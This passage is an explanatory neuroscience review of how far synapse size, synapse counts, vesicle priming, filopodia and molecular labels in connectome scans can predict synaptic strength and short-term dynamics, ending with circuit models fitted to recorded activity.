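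Finally, the synapses themselves may have changed. The average response of whole dendrites stayed stable across sessions, which makes drift in the stimulation a less likely explanation. Rais and Wiegert interpret the changes at single spines as a reconfiguration of connections, but say chance variation in release and in the calcium response could contribute.

Rewiring is hard to distinguish from unreliable detection, which could produce as much apparent change on its own. If spines never changed and each had a 9% chance of a detectable response in each of five sessions, 82% of those that responded at all would do so only once, about the same as in the experiment. But only about 1.6% of those responders would respond three times and 0.1% four times, well below the 4.6% and 1.1% that Rais and Wiegert observed. Some spines must therefore have been persistently more responsive than others.

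The value of 0.27 is therefore better read as a rough lower limit on the relation between size and long-run strength than as a refutation of Holler and colleagues. It is a bigger problem for estimating a synapse's strength on a particular day, because a given spine was not significantly larger in sessions when it responded than in sessions when it did not. If the changes in response were real, they were not reflected in the spine's size.

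### How precisely do neurons control synapse size?

If a synapse's size reflects its history, two synapses with the same history should be the same size. Bartol and colleagues tested this with pairs of spines on the same dendrite that received input from the same axon. The two spines in a pair had nearly identical head volumes, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites differed far more, with a coefficient of 0.39.

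Spine head volumes in the tissue varied 60-fold. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 sizes would fit into this range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Each size would be roughly 17% larger than the one before. Since 26 is about 2^4.7, a synapse could store 4.7 bits of information in its size.

They describe these as 26 distinguishable strengths, but did not measure strength. They calculated the figure from 17 pairs, assuming that strength closely follows size. They also inferred that neck length matters little for strength, because the necks in a pair did not match. Parajuli and colleagues' recordings suggest that it does matter. The two findings are compatible if neurons don't adjust neck length to a synapse's history, even though neck length affects the voltage at the cell body.

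Such closely matched sizes are surprising when release is so unreliable. Bartol and colleagues suggest that a synapse adjusts its size to activity averaged over many spikes. If each spike has a probability p of causing release, the number needed to average out the randomness to a coefficient of variation CV is

n = (1 − p)/(p × CV²)

With p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, this gives about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. Size would then reflect past activity over a long period, which is another reason to expect it to predict average strength better than it predicts any single response.

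Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, measured 1,960 synapses between pyramidal neurons in one layer of mouse visual cortex. The sizes fit two overlapping groups better than one. About 77% of synapses were in a group with a typical head volume of 0.04 cubic micrometres, and the rest were in a group with a typical volume of 0.17. Within each group, size varied continuously.

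Dorkenwald and colleagues then examined 160 pairs of neurons joined by exactly two synapses. In about 82% of these pairs, the model assigned both synapses to the same group. After they accounted for the group, the remaining variation in size was uncorrelated between the two synapses. They speculate that much of this variation comes from spontaneous fluctuations, which other researchers have observed in spines even after drugs had blocked neural activity.

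On this account, the shared history of two neurons would determine little more than whether their synapses are small or large, which is much less than 4.7 bits of information. But the two studies examined different brain regions and different kinds of pair. Bartol and colleagues compared spines on the same stretch of dendrite, whereas half of the cortical pairs were more than 46 micrometres apart, so local conditions might have made the synapses within each hippocampal pair more alike.

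The evidence for two peaks in the cortical data is also modest (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when the sample included synapses from axons of unknown origin. Dorkenwald and colleagues think this happened because that sample mixed cell types with different size distributions. If they are right, one conversion from size to strength may not suit every cell type.

### Counting synapses in the fly

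Researchers who model fly brains usually estimate a connection's strength by counting its synapses rather than measuring their size. In FlyWire, Dorkenwald and colleagues found that a typical connection has fewer than ten synapses, but 14,969 connections have more than 100 and 27 have more than 1,000. *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* concludes that systematic differences in strength between connections in the fly's olfactory system come largely from the number of synapses.

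Counting synapses would be misleading if some neurons made a few large synapses and others made many small ones. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022), in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, checked for this in a fly larva by measuring 540 synaptic contacts in 80 connections, including both excitatory and inhibitory ones. The number of synapses in a connection predicted its total contact area well (R² = 0.905), and knowing the types of neuron involved improved the prediction only slightly.

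A high R² is partly expected, because a connection's total area usually grows as contacts are added. Single contacts varied about tenfold in area, and these differences average out only when a connection has many contacts. If the areas vary independently and follow the skewed distribution that Barnes and colleagues describe, the typical error in estimating a connection's total area from its contact count is about 80% for one contact, 25% for ten and 8% for 100. Counts are therefore least reliable for the smallest connections, which are also the most common. Barnes and colleagues made no recordings, and they rely on Holler and colleagues' result in mice to infer strength from area.

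Liu, Davoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic features underlying diverse synaptic connection strengths and subcellular computation*, matched electrical recordings from neurons in the fly's olfactory system with the same types of neuron in a connectome. The response at the cell body to one spike depended on synapse density, which is the number of synapses divided by the receiving neuron's surface area. A larger neuron has more membrane through which current can leak, so the same number of synapses changes its voltage less. Location also mattered, since some inputs landed mainly on the receiving neuron's axon and did not fit the pattern for inputs to its dendrites.

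In *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers in Drosophila*, Moreno-Sanchez, Vasserman and colleagues (2024) simulated neurons that respond to approaching objects, using the neurons' real shapes and synapse positions. The shape of the dendrites evened out the responses to single synapses at different distances from the cell body, so the combined response rose roughly in proportion to the number of synapses.

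Predictions for whole circuits have had mixed success. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* compares predictions from the connectome with the measured visual responses of 91 types of fly neuron. The predictions were accurate for some properties, such as the pattern orientation a cell prefers, but poor for others, such as the size of the area of the visual field it responds to. Inaccurate estimates of synapse strength could explain the poor predictions, but so could other properties of the neurons that a wiring diagram leaves out.

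## What does a synapse's size not show, and can it be recovered?

A synapse's size partly indicates how many release sites (N) and receptors it has, and the receptors help set its quantal size (q). Size indicates release probability (Pv) less reliably. Raising N or q enlarges every response in a burst by the same factor, whereas raising Pv enlarges the first response but also uses up vesicles faster. A modeller who gets Pv wrong therefore gets both the synapse's strength and its short-term plasticity wrong. The error could be large, since Pv varies a hundredfold across synapses, according to *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming* (Aldahabi, Balint and colleagues, 2026).

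### Priming and fusion

A release site can fail for two reasons. It may not hold a primed vesicle, or it may hold one that doesn't fuse when the spike arrives. So

Pv = chance that the site holds a primed vesicle × chance that a primed vesicle fuses.

A correct value of Pv is not enough to predict how a synapse will respond to a burst of spikes. Suppose that at one synapse 40% of sites hold a primed vesicle and 60% of primed vesicles fuse, while at another the figures are 80% and 30%. Both have a Pv of 0.24. If a second spike comes before any new vesicle is ready, the second response will be 40% of the first at one synapse and 70% at the other.

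Lin, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Number and relative abundance of synaptic vesicles in functionally distinct priming states*, use a two-step model of priming in which a vesicle docks loosely, then tightly, and only tightly docked vesicles can fuse. Both steps are reversible, so a resting synapse keeps a steady share of its vesicles in the tight state. Calcium speeds up the forward steps, so if few vesicles are primed at rest, a burst can prime vesicles faster than it uses them, and the responses grow.

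### Doubling release probability with one amino acid

Vesicles need the protein Munc13-1 for priming. Aldahabi and colleagues studied a more active version, in which the amino acid lysine replaces histidine at position 567. Mice with two copies of the altered gene do not survive, so the team bred mice with one altered and one normal copy, then deleted the normal copy from the adults' hippocampal neurons with a virus. They recorded from connected pairs of neurons in which a pyramidal cell excited a fast-spiking interneuron, an inhibitory cell that can fire very rapidly.

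The researchers first recorded ordinary responses, then raised calcium and added a drug to increase release. Under these conditions, they estimated q, the response to a single vesicle, from the small responses at the end of a burst that depleted the synapse. They assumed that every site had released a vesicle in the largest response, so dividing that response by q gave N, the number of sites. Dividing the ordinary mean response by the largest response gave Pv, the probability that a site releases a vesicle under ordinary conditions.

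| Munc13-1 | N | Pv | q | N × Pv × q | Measured mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.5 | 0.30 | 26.1 pA | 82 pA | 93 pA |
| Altered | 11.4 | 0.62 | 27.5 pA | 194 pA | 184 pA |

The responses are currents in picoamperes (pA), and N is the number of sites in the whole connection. Neither N nor q differed significantly between the two groups.

The last two columns roughly match because N and Pv are defined so that, for any one connection, the product equals the mean response. The match is therefore not independent evidence. The columns differ only because the table multiplies averages taken across connections, and a product of averages generally differs from an average of products.

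A second method gives better evidence that N and q stayed the same. If sites release independently and with equal probability, the response varies from trial to trial according to

variance = q × mean − mean²/N.

Plotting the variance against the mean at several levels of release gives a curve whose shape determines N and q. By this method, N was 9.7 in normal connections and 10.3 in altered ones, and q was 29.6 pA and 25.7 pA, respectively. The analysis included only six altered connections, so it could easily have missed a modest change in N.

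The altered synapses also depressed more during bursts. Aldahabi and colleagues fitted the two-step model to these responses and estimated that the primed share of docked vesicles had risen from 0.44 to 0.64, while the chance of fusion had risen only from 0.60 to 0.66. Most of the increase in Pv therefore seems to come from priming.

To see whether the active zones had changed, the team labelled Munc13-1 with antibodies and examined it under a high-resolution light microscope. The number of Munc13-1 clusters tends to track the number of release sites. Synapses onto fast-spiking interneurons had about 15% more clusters after the change.

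The altered protein had a much larger effect on synapses onto O-LM cells, another type of inhibitory neuron. Responses there were 8.6 times as large as in normal mice, and about five times as large as in mice with the same genes as the imaging controls. The number of clusters did not change detectably, so counting them would have missed this large change in strength. The team did not use electron microscopy, so the experiment does not show whether a connectome scan would have revealed a difference.

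### One axon, two kinds of synapse

Differences this large also occur naturally. In *Different states of synaptic vesicle priming explain target cell type–dependent differences*, Aldahabi, Neher and Nusser (2024) compared the same two kinds of connection in mice with normal Munc13-1. A single pyramidal cell's axon can contact both kinds of interneuron at terminals a few micrometres apart, and Pv is about ten times as high at the terminals on fast-spiking cells.

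In one study's fits, synapses onto fast-spiking cells had a primed share of 0.44 and a fusion chance of 0.60, compared with 0.07 and 0.36 at synapses onto O-LM cells. Priming thus accounts for about a sixfold difference between the two kinds of synapse, and fusion for less than a twofold one.

During 15 spikes at 100 per second, responses in fast-spiking cells fell to 14% of their initial size. Those in O-LM cells grew at first, and after the ninth spike the two connections were about equally strong. A model that gave both connections the same fixed strength would be badly wrong for isolated spikes but nearly right late in a burst.

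The team estimated these shares by fitting a model rather than counting primed vesicles, so it checked them with two drugs. One lets more calcium into the terminal, which should increase fusion. In the fits for O-LM cells, this drug raised the chance of fusion from 0.33 to 0.85 and barely changed the primed share. The other drug, which activates Munc13 proteins, raised the primed share from 0.08 to 0.34 and had little effect on the chance of fusion.

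Priming can also vary among synapses of a single type. Lin and colleagues studied 50 calyx of Held synapses, giant synapses in the auditory brainstem of rats. They could explain the differences in strength and short-term plasticity by assuming that all 50 had the same chance of fusion and varying only the primed share.

However, *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* reports that among connections from pyramidal cells to fast-spiking cells, N accounted for 63% of the variation in response size, q for 25% and Pv for only 12%. About half of the variation in N came from the number of synapses per connection, which a connectome records directly.

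Dürst and colleagues, by contrast, found that strength tracked Pv closely in low calcium. They studied a different kind of synapse, but calcium may also explain part of the disagreement. In the fast-spiking connections, Pv varied more in 2 millimolar calcium (coefficient of variation 0.36) than in 6 millimolar (0.14). At still lower calcium levels, Pv might explain more than 12%.

Learning may change priming too. Both studies by Aldahabi and colleagues cite experiments in which priming a larger share of vesicles could account for long-term potentiation. Potentiation can also enlarge a synapse, so size may reflect part of the change. But a model that relied on size would omit any part stored only in priming.

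### Looking up the dynamics by cell type

A scan shows which cell receives each synapse, and cell type helps predict Pv. Physiologists could therefore measure typical dynamics for each pair of cell types, and modellers could look them up.

Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues collected data of this kind for *Local Connectivity and Synaptic Dynamics in Mouse and Human Neocortex* (2021). They recorded from up to eight neurons at once in slices of mouse visual cortex and surgically removed human cortex. They found 1,665 connections out of 22,833 possible ones. They triggered eight spikes at various rates, then four more after a pause to see how the synapses recovered.

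The dynamics of excitatory synapses varied mostly with the type of the receiving cell, as in the hippocampus. The dynamics of inhibitory synapses varied partly with the type of the sending cell, but overlapped considerably between types.

Synapses still varied widely within most pairs of cell types. Cell types differed mainly in how much the response varied from trial to trial, while much of the variation in strength was within types. Researchers might therefore use cell type to estimate a synapse's typical dynamics and size to help distinguish strong synapses from weak ones. To test this, they would need to record from and then image connections of many types, but Holler and colleagues did so for only one.

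A modeller would also have to recognise the types in a scan. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, sorted inhibitory neurons by whether their synapses landed close to the receiving cell's body, far from it, or on other inhibitory cells. They matched these groups to three standard classes that physiologists define by molecular markers. The match is approximate, and a cell assigned to the wrong class would get the wrong dynamics at all its synapses.

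A modeller also cannot simply use mouse values for a human brain. Campagnola and colleagues found that human synapses between excitatory neurons varied much less from trial to trial than mouse ones. The human synapses' short-term plasticity also changed with depth in the upper layers of the cortex.

### Can a scan show which vesicles are primed?

If tight docking is visible, a detailed enough scan could measure priming at each synapse. Work on frozen tissue suggests that vesicles within 5 nanometres of the membrane may be primed, while those 5 to 10 nanometres away are only loosely docked. Chemical fixation shrinks these gaps, so the primed vesicles in ordinary electron micrographs might be those that touch the membrane.

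The two kinds of hippocampal synapse offer a good test of whether touching the membrane indicates priming. If it did, the share of vesicles touching the membrane should be about six times as large at synapses onto fast-spiking cells as at synapses onto O-LM cells. Aldahabi and colleagues report that their laboratory had already compared the two using electron tomography, which builds three-dimensional images from views at many angles. The laboratory found a similar density of docked vesicles (those touching the membrane) at both, about 135 per square micrometre of active zone, in chemically fixed slices and in slices frozen under high pressure.

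Physical docking may therefore not mean that a vesicle is primed, or the relevant difference may be too subtle for these images to show. For example, Munc13-1 may take two orientations relative to the membrane. Whole-brain scans are even coarser, and in FlyWire's images a 5-nanometre gap would be about one voxel wide even at the best angle.

Counting docked vesicles may still help estimate release probability within a single cell type. The review *Correlative Live-Cell and Super-Resolution Imaging to Link Presynaptic Molecular Organisation With Function* (Jackson, Compans and Burrone, 2022) reports that the count correlates with release probability among synapses of one type of neuron. Between types, synapses with similar counts can have different release probabilities, so a modeller would need a separate conversion from count to probability for each type.

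### Recognising silent synapses

Sandberg and Bostrom worried that silent synapses, which have no working AMPA receptors, look like any other synapse. *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex* (Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett, 2022) found that many of them may have a distinctive shape.

The researchers swelled tissue from the visual cortex of four adult mice to four times its original width, labelled the receptors with antibodies, and examined 2,234 protrusions on pyramidal neurons. About 30% were filopodia, thin protrusions without a distinct head. The researchers identified these by checking whether the head was less than 1.3 times as wide as the neck and whether the protrusion was more than three times as long as its head was wide. Most filopodia had a sending partner and NMDA receptors, but no detectable AMPA receptors. About a quarter of all the synapses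 appeared to be silent.

Antibodies can miss small amounts of protein, so Vardalaki and colleagues also released glutamate beside single protrusions in living slices. All 21 spines they tested produced a response at the cell body, and none of the 22 filopodia did. Filopodia did respond once the team removed the magnesium that blocks NMDA receptors at rest, so a long neck was not blocking the signal. This suggested that the filopodia had not responded earlier because they lacked AMPA receptors.

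None of the 22 filopodia responded, but the true share that are active could still be as high as about 13% (the upper 95% limit). The result for spines is weaker evidence of how common silent spines are, because the team had set the laser's power so that nearby spines gave large responses.

The shape of a synapse that has just become active may also be misleading. When the researchers repeatedly paired glutamate at a filopodium with a spike in the receiving neuron, AMPA responses appeared within minutes. Nine of the 15 filopodia became shorter and six became longer. The paper does not describe any of them growing a head, so some newly active synapses might still look like filopodia in a scan.

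*Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* reports only 0.005 filopodia per micrometre of dendrite in electron microscope images of adult mouse visual cortex, compared with 0.69 synapses. This may not contradict the results above, because the study counted a protrusion as a filopodium only if it formed no postsynaptic structure, which would exclude the silent synapses that Vardalaki and colleagues describe. Researchers could resolve the matter by applying one definition of shape to electron microscope images and receptor labels from the same tissue.

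Both tests would miss some silent synapses. *Activation of silent synapses driven by emerging technologies* distinguishes synapses that lack AMPA receptors from those that have them but release too little transmitter. Finding the second kind would again require knowing the release probability.

### What molecular labels can add

Labelling AMPA receptors is more direct than judging by shape, but the label must reflect how the receptors work. Vardalaki (2023), in *Functional and ultrastructural investigation of mouse and human dendritic spines*, tested this in human pyramidal neurons by recording electrically from spines and then measuring the receptor proteins in physically expanded tissue. The ratio of AMPA to NMDA responses corresponded closely to the ratio of the two proteins. This supports using labels to find silent synapses and compare receptor content, but it does not show that a label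 can give a synapse's full strength, which also depends on neurotransmitter release.

This kind of expansion microscopy could in principle supply such labels across a whole connectome. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues considered it relatively mature but noted that most connectomes still lacked detailed molecular information.

Labels for the sending side are harder to interpret, because the amount of a protein may not show what it is doing. In the 2026 experiment on Munc13-1, a much stronger synapse onto O-LM cells had about the same number of clusters as a weaker one. In the earlier work on fast-spiking connections, the amount of Munc13-1 likewise tracked N but not Pv. Estimating Pv from labels would probably require a marker of the protein's state or of the primed vesicle.

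A label can also help without measuring priming. Aldahabi and colleagues used the protein Elfn1 to identify excitatory synapses onto O-LM cells. A related protein, Munc13-2, is also concentrated at these synapses, although deleting its gene did not significantly change the response. Such labels could identify the type of connection when an incomplete scan doesn't show the whole receiving cell, and a modeller could then look up the typical dynamics of that type.

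### Fitting strengths to recorded activity

Modellers can also treat synaptic strengths as unknowns and adjust them until a simulated circuit's activity resembles recordings from a living brain. Ito and colleagues did this with a model of a patch of mouse visual cortex that had about 67,000 neurons and 24 million connections. They took connection probabilities from electron microscopy and drew the initial strengths from distributions that the Allen Institute had measured in pairs of neurons.

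At each training step, the software showed the model a grey screen and moving stripes. It compared the model's firing rates and preferences for certain directions with data from 3,156 neurons in 48 mice, then calculated how a small change in each strength would affect the mismatch. In simplified form, the update was

new strength = old strength × e^(−step size × slope)

where the slope is how fast the mismatch grows as that strength increases. Because the multiplier is always positive, an excitatory connection can't become inhibitory. Training took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor. The trained model also responded more realistically to natural images, which it had not seen in training.

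Estimated strengths can match recorded activity and still be wrong. Suppose two neurons always fire together and jointly raise a third neuron's voltage by 3 millivolts. One might contribute 1 millivolt and the other 2, or the reverse, and recordings of normal activity would be the same either way. To find out which, an experimenter would have to make one neuron fire without the other. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend targeted interventions of this kind because passive recordings are often consistent with several sets of strengths.

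Ito and colleagues showed this problem in their own model by training ten more versions without requiring the connection strengths to follow the measured distributions. These matched the recorded activity about as well as the originals but had different wiring rules. In the originals, for example, connections within the upper layers tended to be stronger between neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. That pattern disappeared in the new versions, and neurons with similar preferred orientations tended to have weaker connections.

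The team also compared the learned strengths with synapse areas from a scan of mouse visual cortex that had supplied connection probabilities for the model. Researchers had also recorded the activity of neurons in this tissue. Excitatory connections between neurons that preferred similar directions tended to be stronger in the model and to have larger synapses in the scan. In the scan, the trend was significant for all excitatory connections together, for those from the upper layers to layer 5, and for those within layer 5. Most other pathways had too few measured synapses for a useful test.

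The agreement is encouraging because the initial strengths did not depend on the neurons' preferred directions. But the model's neurons do not correspond to particular cells in the scan, so the comparison tests only a general trend, not whether any one synapse has the right strength. The comparison also assumes that area is a reasonable substitute for strength.

Each connection in this model has a fixed strength during a simulation, with no facilitation or depression. Ito and colleagues consider this suitable for simulating a few seconds of activity, but short-term plasticity can change responses severalfold within that time. Fitting could also estimate these short-term changes, but the extra unknowns would give the model even more ways to match the same recordings.
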